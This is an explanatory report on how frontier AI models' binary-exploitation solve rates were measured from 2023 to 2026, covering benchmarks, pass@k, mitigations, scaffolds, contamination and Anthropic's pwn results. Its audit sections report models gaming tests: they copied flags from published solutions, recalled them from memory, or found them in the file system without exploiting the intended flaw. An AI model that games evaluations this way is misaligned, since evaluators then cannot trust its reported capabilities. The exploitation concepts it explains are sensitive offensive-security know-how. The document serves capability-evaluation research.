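# How Often Frontier AI Models Solve Binary-Exploitation Challenges, 2023 to 2026

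## What a binary-exploitation solve rate measures

Binary exploitation, which competitors in security contests call "pwn", means making a compiled program do something its design forbids, usually through a memory error. Security researchers do this to learn how serious a flaw is and whether a defence holds, and attackers do it to take over machines. Since 2023, AI developers, universities and government institutes have given problems of this kind to successive frontier models, the most capable language models of their day, and published the share each model solved, known as the solve rate. The rate depends on the budget, tools and number of attempts allowed, and on what the testers counted as a solution. A solve rate of 80% can mean that a model crashed four programs in five, or that it took control of four in five at least once in thirty tries.

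### From a faulty line to running code

A memory-corruption bug is a flaw that lets an input make a program read or change memory it should not. That memory is mostly in two regions, the stack and the heap. The stack holds the working data of the functions a program is running and the address to which each function returns. The heap is a pool from which the program takes and returns blocks of memory as needed, in no fixed order. Models fail challenges involving both regions because they have to work out where each value is while the program runs, which they can seldom do from source code alone. The heap usually causes more failures because its layout depends on what the program has done since it started, so an input that works on one run can fail on the next.

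A program might copy a visitor's name into a heap block without checking the name's length, while the next block holds the program's own record of the size and location of some other data. An exploiter must first find an input that makes the program run this copying code. An overlong name then overwrites the record, and the program crashes when it later uses that record. The crash shows that the bug is real but gives the exploiter no control. If the exploiter can change the record in a predictable way, they have a limited primitive. They then try to extend it until they can make the program read and write memory at any address they choose. This may let them change a value that determines which instructions run next (a control-flow hijack) and finally run instructions of their own choosing (code execution).

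Real exploits sometimes skip a stage. A stack bug, for example, can lead almost straight from the crash to a hijack because a return address is nearby. But the stages follow this order often enough for test designers to build on it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the sequence into 16 graded steps.

The word "primitive" matters most for the later stages. *PrimSynth* (2026), a paper on Linux kernel vulnerabilities, credits Branco and colleagues with first formally defining it, in 2018, as an attack capability that an attacker can potentially gain from a vulnerability. Their model has five properties, which amount to freedom to choose the address, content, operation, number of uses and timing. A 2020 refinement added that the capability should be reasonably generic. An overflow that changes one neighbouring record, once, gives an attacker almost none of these freedoms, while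 reliable reading and writing at any address gives most of them and can be reused in later steps.

### Why defences lower the score

Operating systems, compilers and browsers include mitigations, which make a bug harder to exploit without removing it. Address randomization places code and data at unpredictable locations, so a model that can write anywhere in memory still has to find the useful targets. A stack canary is a secret value stored near a function's return address. The program checks the canary before the function returns. An overflow that overwrites the return address usually changes the canary too, in which case the program halts and the attempt fails. Sandboxing isolates a component, so a model that controls the component's memory needs a way out of the sandbox, in addition to the original bug, to control anything outside it.

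Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, measured how much such defences matter. Their benchmark holds 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. They first ran every model with the defences off, then repeated the successful tasks with standard defences on. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not on public release, went from 157 successes to 45. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from 120 to 21, and its predecessor GPT-5.4 from 54 to 3. GPT-5.5 therefore solved a little over twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with the defences off, and seven times as many with them on. The factor of seven is rough because the counts behind it are small and come from single attempts. Even so, the measured gain between the two generations clearly depends on whether the defences are on.

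### Four kinds of success

The oldest tests in this field are capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs, in which the solver retrieves a secret string, the flag, from a vulnerable system. A model can rarely guess the flag, so retrieving it is convenient evidence of a solve. But CTF designers make their challenges solvable, usually by building them around a bug planted in a small program. A real bug may be impossible to exploit, and Wang and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for failure in their benchmark.

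In a second family of tests, the model only has to cause a crash. *CyberGym* (2025) gives an agent (a model that acts through tools) a program's source code and a description of a historical bug. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. This is easy to check automatically across all 1,507 tasks, but the check does not show which bug caused the crash. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) reviewed one complete run by the model GLM-5.3 and found inputs that triggered a different bug that the repaired version also fixed. In one task, the intended bug was in the code for one kind of font table, but the model's input triggered a missing check in the code for another. When they counted only inputs that triggered the intended bug, the pass rate fell from 85.3% to 78.8%. The lower figure is an estimate, because a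 language model helped reach these verdicts and nobody has yet validated them independently.

The third thing a test can count is demonstrated primitives. Lee and Brumley's grader places a random value in memory and checks whether the submitted code can fetch it, so a model gets no credit for only claiming it can read memory. When two models both fail to take over the target, such tests can show that one came much closer. The fourth and strictest criterion is code execution on real software. ExploitGym applies it by checking first that the model captured a flag and then that the exploit used the intended bug. The second check cut GPT-5.5's count from 210 to 120.

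A rise on one of these tests is not evidence of an equal rise on another, as Lee and Brumley's results on a single set of 41 V8 bugs show. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 triggered 5 of the bugs, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, triggered 16. Kimi K2.6 would therefore score about three times as high on a crash test, but both would score zero on a test of primitives because neither built one. Of two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24 bugs and Mythos Preview triggered 37, about half again as many, but Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 and Opus 4.7 on none.

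Suppose that an exploit has five stages and that a model gets through each with probability 0.5, independently of the others. It then completes about 3% of exploits. A successor that gets through each stage with probability 0.8 completes about 33%, roughly a tenfold increase, while a test of only the first stage, causing a crash, would show a rise from 50% to 80%. If the successor had improved only at the first stage, the crash test would show the same 30-point gain, but complete exploits would rise only from 3% to 5%.

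Solve rates also stop separating the best models once a test is saturated, meaning that those models solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* argues that this happened in 2026. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview were close to their maximum, so similar scores hid a large difference in the ability to develop exploits. A solve rate that levels off near 100% is therefore not evidence that progress has stopped.

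### Several attempts at the same challenge

Language models choose their output partly at random, and the same model can fail at a challenge on Monday and solve it on Tuesday. Testers often let it try several times and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The usual estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For a challenge with n recorded attempts, of which c succeeded, it is

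pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts every group of k attempts that one could pick from the record, and the numerator counts the groups that consist only of failures. Their ratio is the chance that a random group contains no success. If there are fewer than k failures in the record, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1. The benchmark's score is the average of the result over all challenges.

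Calculating pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the observed success rate, gives a result that is too low on average, as Chen and colleagues showed. With one success in ten attempts and k = 5, this formula gives 41%, while the estimator gives 50%, because half of all groups of five include the successful attempt. The formula is exact only when p is the true success probability and the attempts are independent. Under those conditions, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt fails thirty times in a row with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%, so its pass@30 is about 96%.

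| True success rate per attempt | pass@3 | pass@10 | pass@30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |
| 50% | 88% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

The table implies that the number of attempts allowed affects which improvements are visible in a trend. At thirty attempts, a model whose single-attempt solve rate rises from 1% to 10% gains 70 percentage points, while one whose rate rises from 10% to 50% gains about 4. A chart of pass@30 would barely show the second improvement, even though the model goes from succeeding in one attempt in ten to succeeding in half. A chart of single-attempt scores would show that improvement clearly but make the first look minor.

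These figures describe one challenge. When a model averages 10% over a whole benchmark, its pass@30 depends on how its successes are spread across the challenges. It is 96% if the model has a 10% chance at every challenge, but only 10% if the model always solves a tenth of them and never solves the rest. Real results lie in between. Codex, an early code generator from Chen and colleagues, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had been equally hard for it, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them. Converting a published single-attempt score into a pass@30, or the reverse, therefore requires the results for each challenge.

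The method also rests on two assumptions that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out: the attempts are independent, and n is reasonably large relative to k. Attempts are not independent if an agent reads notes from its earlier tries. Many exploitation tests also run exactly k attempts because of cost, so the estimate for each challenge can only be 0 or 1. ExploitBench goes further and uses a best-of-three union, which credits a model with everything it achieved in any of three runs, even if no single run achieved all of it. This is a sensible measure of what a model can do at its best, but it doesn't measure reliability. On the bugs where Mythos Preview achieved code execution at all, it typically did so in two runs out of three.

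Whether pass@1 or pass@k is more informative depends on how the model is used. In ordinary programming, pass@k overstates how useful the model is, because the user may have no way to pick the one good answer out of thirty. Someone running an exploit can usually tell whether it worked, so pass@k is close to the model's practical usefulness when failed attempts have little consequence, as on a private copy of the target. Pass@1 matters more against a live system, where a failed attempt can crash the service and alert its owner.

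### Comparing two generations of models

A difference between two solve rates is weak evidence of a difference between the models unless both were tested with the same task set, number of attempts, token or time budget, scaffold, mitigations, supplied information and treatment of refusals. Test makers have not settled on standard practices for these settings. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in its draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

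Even if the task set stays fixed, a model trained later may have read more public write-ups of the bugs. Lee and Brumley's grader changes memory layouts between rounds so that a copied address fails, but they do not claim to have ruled out memorization. Small task sets also make solve rates noisier. If a model solves half of 41 bugs, and those bugs are treated as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error is about 8 percentage points.

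The budget is the hardest setting to choose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that about 8% of the tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tasks were solved only when a model could spend 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or more, and some took 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand recent models. AISI nevertheless caps its own comparison across model generations at 2.5 million tokens. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the cap keeps results comparable, and AISI acknowledges that it limits what the models achieve. AISI reports that even under the cap, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in the suite. A larger budget would measure the newest models better, but there are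 no older results at that budget to compare them with.

Time limits raise the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues allowed two hours per task, then gave two Anthropic models six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 exploits after half an hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well past the second hour. The gap between the two models therefore widens with the time allowed, and no single limit gives the true gap. Lee and Brumley prefer to cap the number of turns, each a round of thinking plus one use of a tool. They argue that a time limit puts models from slow providers at a disadvantage, and a cost limit does the same to models from expensive ones. But in their data the amount of text per turn varies about threefold between models, so a turn is an imperfect unit as well. Plotting each model's success against its budget would avoid the need to choose a single limit.

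A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and runs its loop of actions. When Lee and Brumley added automatic prompts that urged a model to keep going or to submit partial work, the number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 built a primitive inside the V8 engine rose from 13 to 22. With the same prompts, the number for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more runs ended in technical failures. Because a scaffold that suits one model can hold another back, testing every model with the same scaffold does less to make the comparison fair than it seems to.

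The information a benchmark supplies determines which stages the model must complete itself. At its lowest level, CyberGym provides only the vulnerable code. Level 1, the usual setting, adds a description of the vulnerability, level 2 adds the crash report, and level 3 adds the patch and the patched version. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses only level 1 because the two higher levels reveal parts of the solution. The exploitation benchmarks also differ in what they supply. ExploitGym gives the model an input that triggers the bug but withholds the patch, while ExploitBench provides the patch and leaves the model to find the input. Because of this difference, their scores would not be comparable even on identical bugs.

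Refusals can affect a solve rate more than anything else. Developers train models to decline some security work and add filters that block it. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with the filters off, under access programmes for approved researchers, and still recorded 36 refusals by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 had solved 120 tasks, but it solved none with OpenAI's default filters and ordinary prompts. Giving up too early also lowers the score. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 15, but the logs show that the newer model often stopped early after judging a bug unexploitable. The researchers also ran it below its highest reasoning setting, while they ran most of the other models at their highest. The drop is therefore poor evidence that the newer model was less skilled.

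## Public capture-the-flag challenges, 2023 to 2026

Public CTF challenges provide the longest record of how well language models do at binary exploitation. The record is thin because the early benchmarks contained few pwn tasks and many later results give only a total for all categories.

### The first benchmarks

*Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 problems from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. Only four were binary-exploitation tasks. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of each task and access to a Linux container with standard programming tools, including a debugger. The model had ten turns, and in each it could run Bash or Python code and read the output. It solved 40 of the 100 tasks but none of the four in binary exploitation. GPT-3.5 and two small open models could not produce well-formed commands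 consistently enough to take part.

GPT-4 solved no tasks after its fourth turn. When its first approach failed, it tended to repeat the same commands with small changes. This works poorly in binary exploitation, where the first input seldom works and the solver has to learn from how the program reacts. Four tasks are too few to show that binary exploitation was harder for GPT-4 than other subjects, since a model that solves 40% of such tasks would miss all four about one time in eight.

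Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024), in *NYU CTF Bench*, gathered 200 challenges from seven years of CSAW, a contest that New York University runs for students and professionals. The set includes 39 pwn tasks, enough to estimate a rough solve rate. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a Claude 3 model and the open models Mixtral and Llama 3. The scaffold let a model run commands in a container, decompile a program (convert its machine code into approximate source code), check a flag, or give up. Each model had five attempts at every challenge, and one success counted as a solve. GPT-4 solved 3 of the 39 pwn tasks, GPT-3.5 and Claude solved 1 each, and the open models solved none.

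GPT-4 took both tests, under different rules. The counts for NYU CTF Bench below follow from its published percentages.

| Category | GPT-4 on InterCode-CTF | GPT-4 on NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Binary exploitation | 0 of 4 | 3 of 39 (8%) |
| Reverse engineering | 7 of 27 (26%) | 5 of 51 (10%) |
| Cryptography | 4 of 19 (21%) | 0 of 52 |
| Forensics | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| Web exploitation | 2 of 2 | 1 of 19 (5%) |
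| General or miscellaneous | 20 of 33 (61%) | 0 of 24 |
| All | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

On the harder benchmark, GPT-4 did slightly better at pwn than overall. University-level challenges of nearly every kind were too hard for the early models, so these numbers give little support to the idea that binary exploitation was their special weakness. GPT-4 solved two more pwn tasks than GPT-3.5. The rates don't measure heap exploitation separately, because the published pwn figure covers everything from simple overflows in programs with few mitigations to challenges that require heap exploitation.

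Some of the failures were due more to the models stopping early than to a lack of skill. GPT-4 gave up in 38% of its failures and Claude in 53%, although the scaffold would have let them continue.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) moved to professional-level contests, using 40 tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. It rated each task by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The agent worked in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. Before each command it wrote a reflection on its last result and the state of its plan, but it kept only its last three steps in memory. Of the eight models tested, four (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and o1-preview) solved tasks that had taken humans up to 11 minutes. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken longer.

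Exploitation (pwn) is one of six categories in Cybench, and this headline result combines all six. It shows that no model in 2024 solved a pwn task above the 11-minute line unaided, but it doesn't give a solve rate for pwn.

### Saturation

InterCode-CTF was the first of the three to be saturated. By December 2024, the agent in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) had solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%. The researchers had removed 15 of the original 100 tasks, most of them because they depended on internet resources that were no longer available, and this left only one binary-exploitation (pwn) task. The agent solved it, and the researchers counted binary exploitation among the saturated categories. Their comparison shows a rise from 0% (none of four tasks) to 100% (one of one).

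Newer models accounted for very little of the overall gain on InterCode-CTF. GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in a single attempt with the original ten-turn design, fewer than the 40 that the older GPT-4 solved. It solved 79 with a better scaffold that allowed up to 30 turns and five attempts, installed more tools, and had it plan and write out its reasoning before acting. Using o1-preview, a reasoning-trained model, for the planning added two more.

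Turtayev and colleagues cite a similar case in memory corruption. In 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities, redesigned the agent for two exploitation tests that Meta had published. Scores rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows and from 24% to 76% on advanced memory corruption. The early solve rates were low partly because the scaffolds were poor, so attributing the whole rise in scores by 2026 to better models would ignore the improvements that engineers made to the scaffolds.

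Cybench remained useful for longer. In the system card it published with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic reported testing the model on 35 of the 40 tasks, omitting the other five for technical reasons. The model succeeded in all ten attempts at each task, for a first-attempt score of 100%. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about its best models and was considering whether to keep reporting CTF results at all.

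The score has no breakdown by category, and Anthropic does not name the five missing tasks. A perfect total implies a perfect score on any pwn tasks in the subset, but their number and difficulty are unknown. If the total is below 100%, the pwn solve rate could be far from the average. Anthropic also found that its grading had marked some successful submissions as wrong, so the corrected scores may not match those it published earlier.

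Saturation also depends on the test set-up. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran six other strong models on Cybench, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The median model recovered the flag in only 36% of runs. They allowed at most $3 of model use per attempt, and in at least one task an agent could not reach the target over the network. The gap between 36% and 100% is therefore a poor measure of how far these models are from Mythos Preview. Anthropic showed that a 2026 model can solve these tasks every time when the budget is sufficient and the test environment works.

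### Contests with newly written challenges

A live contest uses challenges that nobody has solved in public before, and it provides a human baseline. Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests in the first half of 2025, and the results varied widely with the level of the event. In March, Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges at picoCTF, the high-school contest from which InterCode-CTF draws, and finished in the top 3% of teams. That month it also solved 19 of 20 challenges in a contest that the training platform Hack The Box organized between AI agents and humans.

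PlaidCTF, among the hardest CTFs, followed on 4 April with challenges that included binary exploitation, reverse engineering and web attacks. Claude made many attempts but solved none of them. A week later it solved none in the DEF CON CTF qualifier either, where many of the world's best teams compete for a place in the final.

These zeros cover every category, including pwn. They show that Claude was below the level of strong professional teams in spring 2025, but not how far below. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved no challenges, and a model close to solving several would have scored the same as one with no chance of solving any. Anthropic does not name the Claude version, so the result can't be attributed to a particular model.

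*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 qualifiers of DiceCTF, whose pwn (binary exploitation) category is among the hardest anywhere. According to a co-author with a background in binary exploitation, language models solved every pwn challenge except the hardest, a Linux kernel exploitation problem.

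This is a competitor's observation, not a measurement. The account of the pwn set names no models, gives no count of challenges, and does not explain how anyone established that a model had produced a given solve. Some teams at the same event openly credited their agents in cryptography, but the claim about pwn comes with no such evidence. A team that used an agent may also have corrected it several times, which a scoreboard doesn't record.

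Contests also count solves differently from benchmarks. If "models solved it" means that at least one team's agent did, the result combines every team, model and attempt in the event. It then resembles pass@k with a very large k, plus any human help. Teams can also spend a lot on models. Macaulay and colleagues mention a team that reportedly spent about $8,000 on model use at a European contest in October 2025, whereas Milner and colleagues allowed $3 per attempt. A single model working alone would probably have solved fewer of the DiceCTF challenges, perhaps many fewer.

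Even with these discounts, the claim would have been implausible a year earlier, and other observations in the same paper fit it. At Insomni'hack, another contest in the 2025–26 season, the top team solved 27 of 30 challenges with AI. The remaining three were a file of about eight gigabytes, a video game on a physical console and a task that required persuading the organisers to do something. Many players report that AI performance jumped around January and February 2026. Macaulay and colleagues attribute this mostly to longer context windows, which let a model hold a whole challenge and a long history of tool output at once, but they don't test that explanation.

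PlaidCTF and DiceCTF together support only a rough statement about timing. In April 2025 one leading model made no progress in a top-tier contest, and by the 2026 season experienced players considered most top-tier pwn challenges to be within reach of models. The two results don't measure a trend because the contests had different authors and challenges. One contest also involved a single developer's model with modest tools, while the other involved many teams using whatever they had.

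### Where models stall: POMA

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *POMA*, built a public test of 55 pwn CTF challenges at three difficulty levels. They ran four models: GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, and two models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek-v4-flash and Qwen-3.6-plus. To compare the models themselves, they used as little scaffold as possible and gave each model the same minimal environment, tools and limits. As well as checking for the flag, they divided the work into eight stages, from understanding the vulnerability to the final effect, and credited a stage only when the target program's behaviour confirmed it.

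In one part of the study, the researchers varied the help each model received on 30 tasks. The first run provided verified facts about the vulnerability, the second added a reference strategy, and the third added a partial skeleton of the exploit code. The researchers scored how executable the resulting code was on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Verified facts | Plus strategy | Plus code skeleton |
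|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.780 | 0.773 | 0.767 |
| Qwen-3.6-plus | 0.757 | 0.787 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.755 | 0.767 | 0.760 |

Neither the help nor the choice of model changed the scores much. Each combination was run only once, so gaps of one to three hundredths could easily be chance, and the researchers decline to rank the models on them. The scores pool the three difficulty levels, so they cannot show whether help matters more on harder challenges. They also aren't solve rates, because code can execute without achieving anything, and even with the least help the model did not have to find the bug.

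Without this staged help, only one of 157 runs reached a confirmed flag. In 114 runs (73%), the model sent input to the program but never established that it had the intended effect. Another 32 runs produced what looked like a leaked memory address, but nobody had verified it and the model had not used it. Sonnet 5's separate stage scores also dropped, from 17 of 55 tasks passed at the strategy stage to none at the implementation stage.

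Most failures came in turning a correct plan into working code. A smaller experiment measured the share of required values that the model put in the right places in its code. The share was 7% without help, and rose to 42% with correct facts about the program and 44% with a code skeleton. It reached 100% only when the researchers also told the model which value belonged where, which left it little to work out. Of the model's 447 revisions, 34 made progress, 380 changed nothing that mattered and 32 undid something that had worked.

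Test conditions probably explain much of the gap between POMA's one flag in 157 runs and the nearly complete sweep of DiceCTF in the same year. POMA's 447 revisions came from 149 runs, or three per run, while human players and full agents revise an exploit many more times. GPT-5.5 was also among the six models that Milner and colleagues ran with a much fuller scaffold, in which a planning agent delegates work to others. Together, those models recovered 1,056 flags in 1,388 valid runs (76%), although that total covers all categories and many easier tasks. POMA is best read as a study of where models fail when they have few chances to correct themselves, and its flag rate is far too low to serve as an estimate of what models could do in 2026.

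Zhang and colleagues conclude from the failures that the software around the model, or scaffold, should track which addresses and values are still valid and check each step against the target. This conclusion fits the history of InterCode-CTF. If they are right, a good scaffold should raise pwn scores more than it raises scores in categories that depend less on the state of a running program. No public benchmark has yet made this comparison.

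### Public write-ups and inflated scores

After a contest, players publish write-ups of their solutions. These end up in training data, and agents with internet access can look them up, so a model's high score on a public benchmark may come from having seen the answers. This becomes more likely the longer a challenge has been public. Nearly half of Cybench's tasks came out after December 2023, when the training data ended for all but one of the original eight models. All 40 tasks had been public for well over a year when Anthropic tested Mythos Preview. Part of the rise in scores between 2024 and 2026 could therefore come from exposure to published solutions.

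Turtayev and colleagues suspected memorization when an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo got stuck and began submitting flags from other tasks. To test this, they asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks. It submitted 9 correct flags, but 7 of them came within one or two turns, which suggested that those tasks were easy, so the test was inconclusive. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark but that their gains from better agent design were real.

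Milner and colleagues examined the full logs of 1,435 attempts on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including InterCode-CTF and Cybench. For each recovered flag, they checked where it first appeared and whether the agent had carried out an attack before that point. Two language models judged the logs independently. Security researchers then reviewed a sample of 92 cases without seeing the models' verdicts. Their conclusions matched 94% of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and 87% of the verdicts that none had.

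Of the 1,056 recovered flags, 73% followed an attack that the agent executed. Human reviewers confirmed that another 11% came from valid reasoning that required no attack. The remaining 16% had neither kind of support. In 151 of these cases, the flag was exposed, so the agent could read it without an attack. In only 17, under 2% of all recovered flags, the agent relied on recall from training or a solution found online.

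Models sometimes obtain a flag without solving the challenge. In a Cybench web task, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its target and took the flag from the published solution in the organisers' public code repository. In an InterCode-CTF task, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download a file it needed, wrote that the challenge was well known, and gave the correct flag from memory.

Cybench had the highest share of unsupported flags in this audit, at 31% of those recovered. When Milner and colleagues counted only flags that followed an executed attack, every model's overall score fell by 17% to 23%. This correction changed the rankings, but it is small compared with the rise from a handful of short tasks solved in 2024 to a full score in 2026. Milner and colleagues report the origin of flags by benchmark but not by category, so the correction for pwn is unknown. It may be smaller than average, since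 a pwn flag is often on a separate server, where an agent is less likely to find it by accident.

The audit cannot distinguish an exploit the model remembers from one it works out itself. If a model has read a write-up of a particular heap challenge, rebuilds the exploit from memory and runs it against the target, the log shows a genuine attack, and the audit counts it as one. The low figure for recall therefore rules out widespread copying of flags, but not of solutions.

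Only new challenges can test how much earlier exposure raises agents' scores. Milner and colleagues cite a comparison from CTFusion, a 2026 benchmark that runs agents on live contests. Its agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in NYU CTF Bench but 6.3% of those in live contests. In the same work, access to web search raised an agent's score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of the extra flags came from published solutions. If the old and new challenges were equally hard, exposure would account for more than half of the score on the old ones. They may not have been equally hard, since live contests vary in difficulty at least as much as benchmarks do. Neither solve rate is specific to binary exploitation.

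Results from live competitions also show that prior exposure to the challenges can't explain every solve. At picoCTF in 2025, Claude solved 32 new challenges that it could not have seen before. It then failed at PlaidCTF, where the challenges were equally new but much harder, so novelty alone doesn't explain the zero scores. If the account of the 2026 DiceCTF qualifiers is roughly correct, models solved hard pwn challenges that had no write-ups at the time.

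Macaulay and colleagues think write-ups explain this success in a broader sense, because models learn general methods from thousands of solved examples and apply them to programs they have never seen, much as human players do after years of reading write-ups. They say models now reliably solve standard stack and heap challenges, which are the most common and most thoroughly documented in the game. Models are also unexpectedly good at browser exploitation, which humans find very hard but which has attracted a great deal of published research. The general methods would carry over to real software whose flaws resemble the documented ones, but would help less with targets that few people have written about.

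Distinguishing this ability from memory of particular challenges would require testing models from 2024 and 2026, with the same scaffold and budget, on pwn challenges written after the newest model's training ended. CTFusion's design comes close, but its published comparison combines all challenge categories.

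## Developers' private binary-exploitation tests, 2025 to 2026

Private tests can avoid two weaknesses of the public record, because nobody has published solutions to them and the developer can report binary exploitation separately. Anthropic reported its results this way in system cards from 2025 and early 2026. The "Pwn" entries in those cards are the closest thing to a record of binary exploitation alone across several generations of one developer's models, but they have gaps, and the set of tasks behind them changed at least twice.

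### Anthropic's pwn suite

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) has the most detailed results. Its suite had nine CTF challenges. In each, the model had to find and exploit a flaw in software on a remote server, either to gain higher privileges or to run code of its choosing. The model worked in Kali Linux with a code editor, a terminal tool that could keep several sessions open, and standard security software such as the decompiler Ghidra. It had 30 attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as a solve. Anthropic monitored the runs for refusals and found no sign that refusals had lowered the scores.

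Anthropic graded difficulty with SOLVE, a scoring system from Irregular, the security company that carried out the evaluation with Anthropic. SOLVE rates a challenge from 0 to 10 based on how complex the code is to analyse, how hard the flaw is to find and the exploit to develop, and how much specialist knowledge the work takes. Challenges below 4 count as easy, those from 4 to 6.9 as medium, those from 7 to 8.9 as hard, and those from 9 up as expert. Anthropic estimated that one person needs less than an hour and a half for an easy challenge, up to four hours for a medium one and far more than four for a hard one, but called these times very rough.

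Five of the nine challenges were easy, two were medium and two were hard. Opus 4 solved five, four of them easy and one medium. Sonnet 4 solved three, all easy.

Some of the nine pwn tasks very likely came from the public Cybench benchmark, because Anthropic also ran 39 of its 40 tasks and counted the results in its categories. The number of pwn tasks is slightly uncertain too. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges overall and Sonnet 4 solved 25. The solves in Anthropic's five categories add up to the same totals, but the challenges add up to 58.

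Three months earlier, Anthropic had used a different set. Its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes 13 pwn tasks that outside experts wrote for the evaluation, so that none could be in the training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5 of the 11 easy tasks and neither of the two medium ones. Anthropic did not run its hard tasks. It planned to use them only if a model solved medium tasks in several categories, including pwn, or if experts judged the model a significant advance. The time estimates were also longer than in May, with up to three hours for an "easy" task.

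In one of these challenges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet searched the file system and found the flag without exploiting the intended flaw. Anthropic does not say whether it counted this as a solve. If it did, the model exploited only 4 of the 11 easy targets.

| Model | Card | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total | Task set or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 5 of 11 | 0 of 2 | not run | 5 of 13 | 13 private tasks |
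| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 9 | new set of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 9 | same 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | – | – | – | none | Cybench subset only |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | – | – | – | no separate score | exploitation merged with other skills |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | – | – | – | chart only, out of 7 | 2 tasks fewer |
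| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | – | – | – | "comparable" to Sonnet 4.6 | known from the Sonnet 4.6 card |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Feb 2026 | – | – | – | 5 of 7 | no split by difficulty |

### Gaps and changes after May 2025

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 has no pwn score. Anthropic considered the model a small upgrade that needed no new safety tests, and it ran only part of its cyber suite. It reported that Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 Cybench tasks and Opus 4 solved 16 of the same 35. In May, Opus 4 had solved 22 of 39. The August set left out at most five of those 39 tasks, so it included at least 17 that Opus 4 had solved in May. At least one of these therefore counted as unsolved in August, either because 30 new attempts all failed or because something in the test had changed. One task changing from solved to unsolved lowers the score by 11 percentage points in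 a set of nine, compared with about 3 in a set of 35.

Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* sorts the challenges into three broad types. One type combines exploitation with reverse engineering, code analysis and cryptography, so the evaluation has no separate pwn score to compare with the earlier ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 restores the separate entry, but its text still describes nine challenges while its results chart counts solves out of seven. The text is probably out of date. It also states that a Claude model solved a network challenge unaided for the first time in the new model's tests, in the same words Anthropic had used for the Claude 4 models six months earlier.

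Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, dated 17 February, has the same mismatch and reports 5 of 7. Anthropic adds that the model performs similarly to Opus 4.6 in every category, including pwn.

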